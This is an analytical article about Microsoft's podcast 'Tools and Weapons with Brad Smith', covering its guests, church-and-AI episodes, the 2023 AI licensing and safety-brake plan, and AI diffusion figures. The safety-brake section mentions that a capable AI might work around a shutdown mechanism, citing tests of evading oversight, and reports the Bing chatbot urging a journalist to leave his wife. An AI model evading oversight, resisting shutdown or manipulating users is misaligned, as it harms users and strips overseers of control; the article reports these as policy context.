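# Tools and Weapons: Brad Smith's Microsoft podcast on technology policy

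## The podcast, its host and its guests

*Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith* is an interview podcast about technology and society. Microsoft produces it, and Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, has hosted it since it began in July 2022. His guests have included prime ministers, ambassadors, chief executives, journalists, two Catholic clergymen and many people from Microsoft. Since 2023, most of the conversations have touched on artificial intelligence. The podcast is named after a 2019 book by Smith and his colleague Carol Ann Browne.

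### Smith's job and the 2019 book

Smith, a lawyer, was a partner at Covington and Burling before he joined Microsoft in 1993. For his first three years there, he ran the legal and corporate affairs team in Europe. He became general counsel in 2002 and spent the next decade settling the company's antitrust disputes with governments and competitors, according to the biography in Microsoft's *About Today in Technology*. He became president in 2015 and vice chair in 2021, according to *Brad Smith*, a short profile from the World Meteorological Organization.

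He now leads roughly 2,000 business, legal and corporate affairs staff in 54 countries, and he speaks for Microsoft in public on AI, cybersecurity, privacy, immigration and many other issues. An older World Economic Forum profile, *Brad Smith*, lists his teams' responsibilities as legal work, patents, philanthropy, public policy and government affairs. Government affairs matters for the podcast because Smith interviews serving ministers while running the department that makes Microsoft's case to ministers.

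The book *Tools and Weapons: The Promise and the Peril of the Digital Age* argues, according to its publisher, Penguin Random House, that companies that create technology must accept more responsibility for its effects and that governments must regulate it faster. In an April 2020 interview with Microsoft Research (2020), Smith reasoned that digital technology is now part of every opportunity a community has and every problem it faces, hence the title. Microsoft had responded by writing six principles for AI: fairness, privacy and security, safety and reliability, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. But Smith conceded that writing principles does not put them into practice. He said a company has to turn them into policies and standards, train its staff, measure compliance, and do all this worldwide.

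Smith saw only one remedy for developers who don't care, which was to enact into law the principles that ought to apply to everyone. He told Microsoft Research that digital technology had probably gone unregulated for longer than any other important technology since the 1850s, while cars, aircraft, food and drugs all have to meet safety standards. He wanted a "regulatory floor" for digital technology.

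This is an unusual argument for a technology executive to make, but it hardly goes against his employer's interest. A company that already plans to build compliance systems has less to lose from a law requiring everyone to have them, and it could gain if the law forces rivals to pay for systems they would otherwise have skipped.

### Format, production and promotion

A trailer of under two minutes appeared on 30 June 2022. Two full episodes followed on 6 July, one with Trevor Noah, then the host of *The Daily Show*, and one with Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand. Microsoft released six episodes in the first four weeks and then nothing until the end of November. The pace has stayed uneven, with a gap of five months in 2025 and another of nearly five in 2026. On average, an episode has come out about every six weeks, although GZERO Media's *Tools and weapons with Brad Smith*,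 a page promoting the June 2023 episode, advertised a new one every month, and Play Podcasts' directory page, *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*, lists the schedule as "Quarterly-ish".

According to Play Podcasts, the median episode is 33 minutes long, and most are between 27 and 35. The two longest interviews, both from 2026, are with Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister (59 minutes), and Cardinal Fabio Baggio (49 minutes). Microsoft publishes transcripts, and until May 2025 nearly every episode description linked to one.

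The credits of a January 2023 episode, *Father Paolo Benanti*, list the show as a Microsoft production in partnership with a company named Listen, with production support from Run Studios. Browne, Smith's co-author and chief of staff, is one of the two executive producers. She was also a guest on the show two weeks after that episode.

GZERO Media, an affiliate of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, promoted the book *Tools and Weapons* and later the podcast. One of its pages has a passage on Microsoft's passionate belief in technology and good policy beside a link to buy the book. The page also includes a quotation from Andy Kroll of *Rolling Stone*, who found the book "not the typical vanity project" and pointed to its account of the Snowden revelations and of Microsoft's lawsuits against the Obama and Trump administrations. GZERO also interviewed Smith about the book, and its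 *What Chernobyl Can Teach Tech* introduces him as one of the people most attuned to the dangers of new technology.

### Who the guests are

In late November 2026 the directory radio.de listed 41 items under *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*, of which 37 are conversations made for the show. The other four are the trailer, two talks by Smith alone, and an August 2024 episode of Trevor Noah's own podcast, *What Now?*, with Smith as the guest. Smith's May 2023 talk is about regulating AI and includes a plan to license powerful models. In his March 2024 talk he compares generative AI to the printing press. The table sorts the 37 conversations by the guest's position at the time, except that anyone who ever worked at Microsoft counts as a Microsoft guest. The episodes are taken from My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*, which runs to February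 2026, and from the two other directories for the six episodes since.

| Kind of guest | Episodes | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| Current or former Microsoft people | 10 | Satya Nadella (twice), Juan Lavista Ferres (twice), Carol Ann Browne, Kevin Scott, Bill Gates, Steve Ballmer, Ryan Roslansky, Kai-Fu Lee |
| Executives elsewhere | 8 | Mathias Döpfner, Strive Masiyiwa, Yves Ubelmann, Bill Anderson, Sultan Al Jaber, Ted Sarandos, Ed Policy, Khaldoon Al Mubarak |
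| Serving politicians and officials | 7 | Jacinda Ardern, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, Nadia Calviño, Meg Whitman, Omar Al Olama, Nathaniel Fick, Doreen Bogdan-Martin |
| Journalists | 3 | Thomas Friedman, Kara Swisher, Maria Ressa |
| Former politicians and officials | 2 | Ben Rhodes, Rishi Sunak |
| Scholars | 2 | Fei-Fei Li, Jeffrey Ding |
| Clergy | 2 | Paolo Benanti, Fabio Baggio |
| Entertainment and fashion | 2 | Trevor Noah, Norma Kamali |
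| A fire chief and a professor, together | 1 | Zachary Wells and Neal Driscoll |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Benanti is a professor as well as a friar. Al Jaber runs an oil company and Al Mubarak an investment fund, both owned by the Emirati state, and counting the two men as officials would raise that group to nine. Reclassifying guests would not much change the main finding that more than a quarter of the conversations are with people who work or once worked for Microsoft.

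Smith also has ties to some of the outsiders. He has sat on the board of Netflix since 2015, and in October 2025 he interviewed its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos. Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, was a fellow Netflix director when he appeared on the podcast in 2022. Microsoft does not mention Smith's board seat in its descriptions of the two episodes, although he may have mentioned it on air. Another guest, Ed Policy, runs the Green Bay Packers, the football team from the city next to Smith's home town.

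None of the guests works on AI alignment, which is research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The nearest are Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision at Stanford, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who talked about how human values can lead to safer products. The feed's item on whether AI might destroy humanity is the one from Noah's podcast, in which Smith explains why he doesn't expect it to. No researcher who fears that outcome has come on the show to debate him.

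The guests also include no declared critic of Microsoft. Swisher, who is known for making technology bosses nervous, is the closest to a tough guest. She and Smith discussed the need to regulate an industry that has gathered a lot of power. Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, spoke about the disinformation that others spread to silence her. Her complaint was about social networks, and so was Ardern's, after a terrorist's livestream of the Christchurch mosque attacks went viral in 2019. Social media, which is not the business that made Microsoft rich, comes off worse on the show than any other part of the industry.

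### Two conversations about the Church and AI

The transcript of *Father Paolo Benanti* is a fair place to check whether Smith asks his guests hard questions, which the guest list can't show, because the subject is responsible AI and Benanti has thought about it for years. He is a Franciscan friar who trained as an engineer, teaches ethics at the Gregorian University in Rome and advised Pope Francis on AI. Microsoft knew him well. He had already appeared on another of its podcasts, #TechFit4Europe, which the company wrote up in *Faith in AI* (2021).

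Smith begins by asking Benanti how a monk's day starts and how many people live in the monastery (six, the eldest aged 101). Judging by their descriptions, other episodes also seem to open with personal topics, such as childhood video games for Al Olama, rural Virginia for Scott and cricket for Nadella. Smith then asks how Benanti came to advise the pope and what made Francis different from his predecessors. The second half is about the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that the Vatican launched in February 2020 and Microsoft signed. Smith asks how it came about, how Catholics, Jews and Muslims found common ground on it, what an engineer should take from it, and where it goes next. Between questions he restates Benanti's answers and builds on them, often at some length, but never disagrees.

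Early on, Benanti recalls a professor who took him to see a highway between Manhattan and Long Island, and then sent him to read the life of Robert Moses, the official who planned it. Moses had the bridges over the highway built too low for public transport to pass under, so that only the better-off could get through. (The transcript reads "taller than the standard", but the story makes sense only if the bridges were lower.) Benanti concluded that "every technological artifact is a displacement of power".

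Smith warmly welcomes Benanti's story of how a bridge can shift power from bus passengers to car owners. He wants to "put an exclamation point" next to it, and he connects it to ChatGPT and to the steps that Microsoft and OpenAI were then taking. But he turns it into a broader question about what technology means for humanity and how to govern it. He doesn't discuss who gains power from ChatGPT and who loses it, a question whose answer would have to include Microsoft. Instead, he asks how Benanti came to advise the Vatican.

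The podcast's title fits poorly with Benanti's account. It suggests that harm comes from how people use a technology, while Benanti holds that harm can be in the design before anyone uses it. Smith does not think that only use matters, since he had told Microsoft Research in 2020 that designers must build in privacy and safety from the start. Still, the two ideas differ, and the conversation would have been better if the speakers had noticed. Benanti later uses the title's image himself, describing technology as a gift and a tool but also "a terrible weapon", and gives undemocratic countries as his example of bad use.

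Benanti speaks openly about Microsoft's close involvement in creating the Rome Call. After he spoke about algorithms and ethics at an event involving Italy's embassy to the Holy See, a Microsoft employee, Pier Luigi Dal Pino, told him that his thinking was close to the company's. Benanti then worked out the idea of a manifesto "with Microsoft and other people", and the drafting followed. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations also joined. Smith describes three dimensions of the Rome Call: principles for those who build AI, a duty to serve everyone and above all the poorest, and care for the planet.

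Microsoft helped to bring about a statement of ethics and then signed it. The statement may still have value, but Microsoft's role raises obvious questions, such as whether any signatory has changed or dropped a product because of it, who checks, and what happens to a company that signs and carries on as before. Smith asks none of these in the January 2023 episode, though his guest is one of the statement's creators. He acknowledges that no single document can answer every question of implementation, and calls this one a guidepost and a "north star". Three years earlier, he had described turning principles into daily practice as the biggest challenge facing Microsoft or any other institution. The two men close by thanking each other, and Smith promises that "we will keep working together".

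Smith discussed the Catholic Church again on 19 November 2026 with Cardinal Baggio, who has spent decades serving migrants and refugees and now helps guide the Church's response to AI. They talked about *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV. An encyclical is a letter of papal teaching that Catholics are meant to take seriously, and popes often address it to non-Catholics as well. When Leo presented this one at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, he demanded that AI "be disarmed", a phrase he said he had chosen to get attention.

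In KQED's *Why Pope Leo Wants to 'Disarm' A.I* (2026), Kim Daniels, who directs a Georgetown University programme on Catholic social thought, explained the encyclical's core argument. Every person has dignity without having to earn it by being useful, and Leo thinks too many AI systems are built on the opposite assumption. AI should help workers, not deskill or watch them. Daniels said Leo does not oppose technology but does not think it is neutral, which is close to Benanti's point about bridges. The writer Christopher Hale discussed the encyclical with Renée DiResta two days after its presentation, and Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* summarised their view that it targets centralised power, not technology.

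If that reading is right, the encyclical is an awkward text for a host from Microsoft, because the pope's worry about a few firms holding too much power would apply to Microsoft, among other firms. Smith's publisher describes the company as one of the largest and most powerful technology companies in the world.

It is hard to know whether Baggio pressed the point, because no transcript of the episode has surfaced and the evidence is Microsoft's description in the radio.de listing of *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*. According to that description, the episode follows the familiar order, starting with the cardinal's missionary years in Latin America and then turning to the document. The topics listed are the future of work, human relationships, equitable access and "new forms of servitude". The description doesn't mention concentrated power or war, though a 49-minute episode had time for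 both. Of the listed topics, equitable access is the easiest for Microsoft to embrace, since a company that sells AI also wants more people to have it.

Other people with Microsoft connections had already welcomed the encyclical, at a time when much of Silicon Valley seemed sceptical, KQED noted. The Polish Catholic site Wiara.pl reported in *Dyrektor Microsoftu* (2026) that a Microsoft director found in it a valuable account of human nature for those who design systems that people interact with. McLellan (2026) reported in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that Gates, the company's co-founder and a guest on the podcast in 2025, endorsed it about three months after publication.

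## The May 2023 episode: a plan for licensing powerful AI models

On 25 May 2023, Smith presented a plan for regulating AI in a speech at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, and Microsoft published a white paper that sets out the plan at greater length. The podcast released a recording of the speech on 30 May as *Governing AI: A blueprint for our future*. The episode has no interviewer, so only Smith raises questions about the plan.

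A week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI models. CNN (2023) reported that Smith had joined OpenAI's call. The two requests were hardly independent. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023) noted, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-4, ran on Microsoft's computers.

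Smith spends much of his speech *Governing AI* on what AI can do for people. For example, a phone camera can check for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. He says it is 97% as good as an ophthalmologist, and the world has 400 million diabetics but only 200,000 ophthalmologists. He then turns to social media, which people once expected to spread democracy but Russia and others later used against it. He wants governments to act earlier with AI, and he makes five suggestions.

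### The five points

The plan starts with the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, published in January 2023. The framework is a guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. Smith promised that Microsoft would apply it to all its AI services, and he wanted the federal government to use its buying power to spread it. Microsoft's white paper, *Governing AI* (2023), proposes a rule for agencies buying AI that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to vital services. They would have to choose a supplier that self-attests to following the framework.

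Microsoft could sign such a statement more easily than most companies because it already had an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, that it considered close to NIST's framework. The Standard turns each of the company's AI principles into goals, and each goal into steps that engineers must take. One goal is to fix predictable failures quickly, so teams have to attack their own system to find harms, measure how often these occur and reduce them. Projects that could injure someone, restrict human rights or affect a person's legal status or life chances go to a separate review. Microsoft counted more than 600 such reviews between July 2019 and May 2023. After one, it rejected a California police department's request for real-time facial recognition on body cameras and in patrol cars.

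All of this is Microsoft's own account, and its process has missed problems. The company tested the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot, for months before launching it in February 2023. A *New York Times* journalist then spent two hours with the chatbot, which urged him to leave his wife. Smith told a Senate hearing that September that Microsoft hadn't envisioned such a use and had fixed the problem by the next day (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). A supplier's promise about itself is weaker than an audit, assessment or certification, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the same hearing that companies turn even those into box-checking.

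The second suggestion is to require safety brakes, meaning ways to slow or switch off an AI system that runs critical infrastructure such as the power grid, the water supply or city traffic. Smith takes the idea from elevators, which people in the 1850s were afraid to ride. At the New York World's Fair in 1854, Elisha Otis rode up on a platform and cut the cable. His brake caught the platform, and the public began to trust elevators. School buses, trains and household electrical circuits have since gained safety devices too.

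Under the white paper's version, the government would decide which AI systems need brakes. Microsoft suggests starting with those that affect large networks, control physical equipment, work with some autonomy and could do large-scale harm. A power company's customer-service chatbot would not meet these criteria. Developers would have to build in the brakes, and operators would have to test them regularly.

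The elevator comparison makes the job look easier than it is. A loss of tension in the cable set off Otis's brake automatically, but a person or another system has to notice that an AI is going wrong before anyone can brake it. Microsoft also raises a harder problem in the white paper: an AI more capable than humans might work around the brake. In response, it cites tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which found that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's model Claude was capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. Those results were reassuring only about the models of early 2023, and Microsoft accepted that the testing would have to continue.

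Smith returned to the fear of uncontrollable AI in *Why AI Won't Destroy Us*, the August 2024 episode taken from Trevor Noah's podcast. He is optimistic that AI won't end humankind, but according to the description in My Podcast Data, he also discusses what everyone has to do "to keep it that way". He had made a similar point at the Senate hearing, where he said that keeping AI under human control, with safety brakes, would help ensure that such threats stay in science fiction. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that uncontrollable AI was science fiction. Smith's claim is more cautious because it implies that the threat could become real if people don't act to prevent it.

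Smith calls the third suggestion the most substantive. He wants the law to follow the way companies build AI, with different rules for three layers:

- **Applications**, such as ChatGPT or a bank's lending software, would mostly come under existing law. A bank that may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages may not do so with AI either, and it can't tell a judge that a machine made the decision. Regulators would need AI specialists to enforce the laws they already have.
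- **Powerful models**, such as GPT-4, would come under new law and preferably a new agency. A developer would have to tell the agency about its testing, meet safety requirements and obtain a licence before deploying the model. Afterwards it would have to monitor the model and report problems.
- **Data centres** that run these models would need a licence of their own. Their operators would have to guard against theft and cyberattack and comply with export controls. They would also need a second off-switch for any AI that controls critical infrastructure.

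Smith connects the layers with an idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to check who their clients are and watch for signs of money laundering. He extends this to "KY3C", which stands for knowing your cloud, customers and content. A model's developer would have to know the cloud data centres where the model is built and runs. Companies that deal directly with a model's users would have to know who those customers are, at least for sensitive uses. A label or other mark should let the public know when content, such as a video, comes from AI.

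The fourth suggestion combines transparency with access to computers. Microsoft promised an annual report on how it manages AI and supported a public register of high-risk AI systems. Smith also asked Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power for universities, and to share it with allied countries. Most universities cannot afford the computers needed to study advanced AI. Microsoft also offered academics access to its own models and OpenAI's, although researchers who depend on a company for access are in a weaker position to criticise it.

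The last suggestion, public-private partnerships, is the vaguest, and the only one of the five that asks for no particular law or spending. Smith wants governments and companies to work together on deepfakes, jobs, skills and climate change. The white paper models these partnerships on the Christchurch Call against violent extremism online and the defence of Ukraine, to which Microsoft says it has given $450 million in money and technology.

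### Who could stop an AI that runs a power grid

Suppose a power company uses AI to balance supply and demand, and the system starts cutting off districts for no good reason. The plan gives different people a way to stop it at each layer.

| Layer | Main rule | Who could stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Application: the grid-control software | Existing law, plus a built-in safety brake | The power company, by slowing the system or switching it off |
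| Model: the powerful model behind the software | A licence before deployment, then monitoring and reporting | The new agency, but mainly in advance, by refusing the licence |
| Data centre: the computers that run the model | A separate licence with security duties | The data centre's operator, with the second off-switch |

On the evening itself, then, only the power company and the data centre's operator have a switch. These may be the same company, since Microsoft says an infrastructure operator could build its own data centre and qualify for a licence. In that case, the second switch would help if the first failed, but not if the managers were reluctant to use either.

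The elevator comparison also fails here, because passengers are safe once an elevator stops, but someone has to keep balancing a power grid after its AI is shut down. The white paper calls for people to remain in control at all times, but its section on brakes doesn't explain who would take over the AI's work, or how fast.

### Licences and large firms

Towards the end of the speech, Smith imagines a listener who thinks the plan is really about Microsoft. He admits that "we fit in at every layer," but thinks it would be a huge mistake to conclude that the plan is only about big companies. Many people will create models, startups will develop applications, and any company can build and run a data centre, as many infrastructure operators already do.

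This answer is convincing for applications, which would need no new licence, but much less so for data centres. In the same speech, Smith describes the ones behind models like GPT-4 as the most advanced AI supercomputing centres the world has ever seen. The one in Iowa where OpenAI developed GPT-4 had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips, according to the white paper. Startups are free to build such a centre, but few could afford to. Most developers would have to rent space from a licensed operator, and Microsoft rents it out. Microsoft also offered to help governments decide which models need a licence and on what conditions, so it would have helped write the rules for its competitors.

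About two weeks after the speech, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Their first argument is that governments could not enforce it. People with bad intentions would not apply for a licence, so officials would have to watch data centres for signs that someone was training a large model. As training gets cheaper, they would have to watch more computers. The cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best freely available language models of the time, took 384 chips and 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest cloud price Kapoor and Narayanan quote. They conclude that licensing would gain governments a few years at most.

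Microsoft's white paper had already conceded that computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and one unlikely to last as algorithms improve. It proposes to start with a computing threshold and soon replace it with one based on dangerous capabilities. But a data centre operator can count the chips a customer uses far more easily than it can determine what the finished model can do. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that the meaning of "dangerous capabilities" is not self-evident. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI* (2024) lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one reason drug-style approval fits the most advanced AI poorly.

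Smith said it was hard to decide who needs a licence, and gave the senators an example. A professor might release a small open-source model that does only four things well, which a threshold based on size would miss, but someone could use it to create a dangerous virus. He also said that licences must not be so difficult to get that only a few big companies can have them.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that licensing would concentrate the industry and could make AI more dangerous. If thousands of applications rely on one model, a single security flaw exposes all of them, and a job applicant rejected at one company may be rejected everywhere. They see the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who are supposed to control it.

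This is hard to reconcile with their first argument, because a rule that nobody can enforce doesn't protect anyone from competition. Both arguments could be right if licensing held back law-abiding startups but not developers who ignored the law, which is plausible. Even so, the licence would bind the big developers, who are likely to reach dangerous capabilities first, and a few years' delay could be very valuable if governments used it to prepare.

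Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, opposed licensing AI because of what he had seen happen with the commission's own licences. It has issued more than three million of them for the use of radio frequencies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalls that the licences gave their holders economic power and then political power, which broadcasters used to wear down their duties to the public. People also broadcast without licences. One illegal station consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expected freely available models to make "pirate AI" just as easy. Wheeler would keep the new agency and the safety standards from what he calls the "Altman/Smith proposal", and apply the standards to everybody. Microsoft is a donor to Brookings, which discloses this below his article.

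Radio is an imperfect comparison because frequencies are scarce, so one station's licence shuts out another. Smith preferred to talk about aircraft. He told the Senate that a model should need a licence to deploy, much as Boeing needs a safety certificate before it can sell a new plane to an airline. Any number of manufacturers can be certified. But very few companies make large airliners, so the example doesn't ease worries about concentration. The effect on competition would depend on where the threshold was set and how much it cost to comply, and the 2023 plan left both open.

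### Spain's regulator

Nearly four weeks after the speech, the podcast released *First Vice President Nadia Calviño*, Smith's interview with Calviño, who was then Spain's first vice president and economy minister. Spain had set up an agency to supervise AI before the European Union passed its AI Act, and Smith asks her why she moved so early. She answers that governments are running out of time. She opposes moratoriums and bans on tools such as ChatGPT, and would rather set standards soon so that companies can adapt.

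Calviño admits to Smith that she will never match the technical expertise of Microsoft or any other big technology firm when supervising algorithms. Spain and the European Commission had therefore launched a "sandbox", a trial in which officials and companies work out the detailed rules together.

Any licensing agency in Washington would face the same shortage and would need help from the companies it licenses, which is how regulatory capture often begins. When Smith and Calviño discuss her agency, he asks what kinds of specialists it needs but not how it will stay independent of the industry. Calviño did not always accommodate Microsoft, however. Smith recalls her telling him that if the company wanted more data centres in Spain, it had better bring more energy too.

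### What became of the plan

Microsoft carried out the parts of the plan that needed nobody else's permission. It published its first annual transparency report on AI in May 2024. It also now applies a capability threshold to itself, similar to the one in the white paper. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft watches its most capable models for early signs of high-risk capabilities and looks more closely at any model that shows them.

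The US government carried out some of the rest of the plan. The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the research computing pool in January 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results, but it created no licences and did not require suppliers to attest that they followed the NIST framework. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The nearest thing to a legal safety brake is in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The act covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, and its human oversight rules include a stop button or a similar way to bring the system to a safe halt.

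Licensing had its best chance in September 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a legislative framework that included licensing by an independent oversight body. Smith praised it at their hearing, and Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft with their children, Smith said he wasn't asking for trust, and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley replied that no such obligation existed.

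Nearly three years later, the United States still had no formal licensing system. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of models before release and explicitly avoided licences. That same month, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk. Critics said this amounted to a licensing regime without legislation or clear rules. Smith thought the government was right to act but complained that businesses could not plan.

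## Episodes on how AI spreads between countries

Smith's 2023 plan dealt mainly with the companies that build and run powerful models. Several later episodes are about the countries that use those models and how that use spreads. Economists call the spread of a technology diffusion, as distinct from its invention.

Smith's favourite source on diffusion is Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University who wrote *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In the episode *Jeffrey Ding*, released on 12 February 2025, Smith calls it the most important technology book of 2024. He says Microsoft bought 600 copies and gave the first to its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

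### Ding's thesis

Ding studied why some great powers overtook others during three industrial revolutions. He thinks they gained more by spreading a general-purpose technology than by dominating a fast-growing new industry, which is the usual explanation. A general-purpose technology has so many uses that it can raise productivity across the whole economy. Electricity is the standard example. Electric cars are advanced and important, but they aren't general-purpose because they only provide transport.

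In Britain between about 1760 and 1840, cotton was the fast-growing industry, but Ding gives more credit to iron machinery, which improved gradually and mechanised many trades. For 1870 to 1914, he points to American machine tools, which cut metal and wood precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. The owner of a broken bicycle could therefore replace one part, and any manufacturer could use the same method. In the late 20th century, Japan did so well in consumer electronics that many Americans expected it to overtake them. Ding argues that Japan failed to do so because the United States spread computers through more of its economy.

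He attributes these successes to the number of people with ordinary engineering skills. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers in the second period. Germany trained enough, but gave them little practice in laboratories and workshops. American colleges, many of them founded with grants of federal land, did better on both counts. A century later, American universities experimented with their own computer science courses while Japan built up a few centres of excellence. The United States also attracted programmers from abroad, including Ding's father, who came from China to study in Iowa City.

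For AI, Ding recommends giving more support to community colleges that train engineers and worrying less about monopolising breakthroughs. Smith takes from the book that a country doesn't need to make its own computer chips if it has a secure supply. He also sees a parallel with Microsoft's approach in the early 1990s, when he worked in Europe. Microsoft wanted copyright law to make companies pay for software, and it invested in teaching people to use it. The theory naturally appeals to a company that sells technology, because it supports buying technology and training people to use it.

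Officials in Washington usually ask Ding why the United States can't pursue invention and diffusion together. He replies that time, talent and political capital are limited, and that most of them go to invention. He adds that the two aims can conflict. China wants to make all its own technology, which slows adoption because its companies can't choose freely among suppliers. This second argument applies more to China than to the United States, which already has many of the leading suppliers.

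A harder problem is that Britain and the United States also invented much of the technology they spread, so it is difficult to tell how much they gained from spreading it and how much from inventing it. Ding partly answers this with his finding that the winners had no particular advantage in training top scientists, but three industrial revolutions are a small sample.

### How Microsoft measures the use of AI

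Two *Special Edition* episodes, from 8 January and 28 May 2026, are about Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. In both, Smith talks with Juan Lavista Ferres, who directs the company's AI for Good Lab.

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. Lavista Ferres is one of the authors, and all of them work at his lab. In outline, they multiply three numbers:

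**AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × an adjustment for mobile phones**

The first number comes mostly from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect diagnostic data. The lab counts who visits ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and similar sites, leaving out people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. In some countries, especially in parts of Europe, most owners refuse to share their data. For these countries, the lab blends the country's figure with the world average. If 40% of a country's recorded users visit AI sites, the world average is 20%, and its people share data at half the average rate, the lab would enter 30%.

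To get the second number, the lab counts computers and tablets per working-age person, then rescales the results so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The number therefore isn't literally a share of people, and a different scale would change the estimated number of AI users in the world even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

To account for phones, the lab assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split their web traffic in general. Misra and colleagues admit this is difficult to validate. Any error would matter most where people mainly go online by phone, as in much of the Global South.

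Lavista Ferres leaves these problems out when he tells Smith in January, "we have a full view of what happens in AI today". Microsoft has good data on many Windows computers and makes assumptions about everything else. The estimates are still useful, because few other sources cover so many countries in the same way, and changes over time are probably more reliable than the levels.

### Leaders, laggards and a doubtful forecast

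The figures below, in percent, come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 |
| Global North | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 |
| Global South | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 |

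The Emirates ranked first throughout, and Singapore was second at the end of 2025 with 60.9%. Smith emphasizes the American position, which slipped from 23rd to 24th in late 2025 before rising to 21st. These moves mean little, because only 0.4 percentage points separated the countries in 20th to 24th place at the end of 2025, and the United States had lost a place only because South Korea overtook it.

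South Korea rose from 25th to 18th in half a year. Lavista Ferres credits government support, a craze for AI pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, and AI models' improved Korean. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. He thinks better Japanese similarly helped Japan in early 2026. The language explanation is plausible, since a chatbot that writes bad Korean is of little use to most Koreans, but the three causes overlapped in time, so the data can't show how much each contributed.

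Smith worries most about the gap between North and South. In January he suggests that in "another year or so" the North's rate could be twice the South's, and Lavista Ferres agrees. Their own figures don't support this. In late 2025, the North gained 1.8 points and the South 1.0, but both grew by just under 8%. If those gains continued, the North's rate would never reach double the South's. At the faster pace of early 2026, reaching double would take about four years.

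The gap in percentage points is nevertheless widening, and its causes are expensive to fix. In the Global South, 11% of people have no electricity and only 65.7% have internet access, compared with 90% in the North. Lavista Ferres expects adoption to stall in some countries once everyone who can easily use AI already does.

When Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, asked how his country could climb from 14th place, Smith told him to invest above all in skills. Smith wants governments to think as hard about spending $10 billion on training as they do about spending it on data centres, which private companies are already building. His main example is the Emirates, which began by training its civil servants. This is a looser idea of skill than Ding's, whose history describes engineers learning to fit a new technology into an industry. That takes much longer than learning to use a chatbot.

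The user figures are not a test of Ding's thesis either. His thesis is about technology that changes how an economy produces things, but Microsoft counts users, so a teenager who makes cartoon portraits counts as much as an engineer who redesigns a factory. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between AI use and national income per person, but the rich countries were already rich long before ChatGPT, so the correlation doesn't show that AI use raises income.

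### Rural America

The May episode covers a gap in AI use within the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft looked at more than 3,100 counties and estimated average AI use at 33% in metropolitan areas, 22% in areas with smaller towns and 16.2% in rural counties. In *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026), Smith told Axios that the uneven spread could deepen existing economic gaps.

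Lavista Ferres says that many American counties have lower rates of AI use than a lot of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, even though the counties have electricity and the internet. He doesn't know why. Smith suggests trust, which is also lower in rural areas, and rightly calls this a hypothesis they still have to test. Education is an obvious alternative. Among counties with at least 10,000 residents, the 15 with the highest AI use all have a college or university, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026).

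Many counties also have too few Windows users in the data for a direct estimate. Microsoft's *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (2026) describes a statistical model that also uses data from neighbouring counties and the make-up of the population. A small county's figure is therefore partly a guess based on how similar people behave, so the broad divide is more reliable than any single county's figure.

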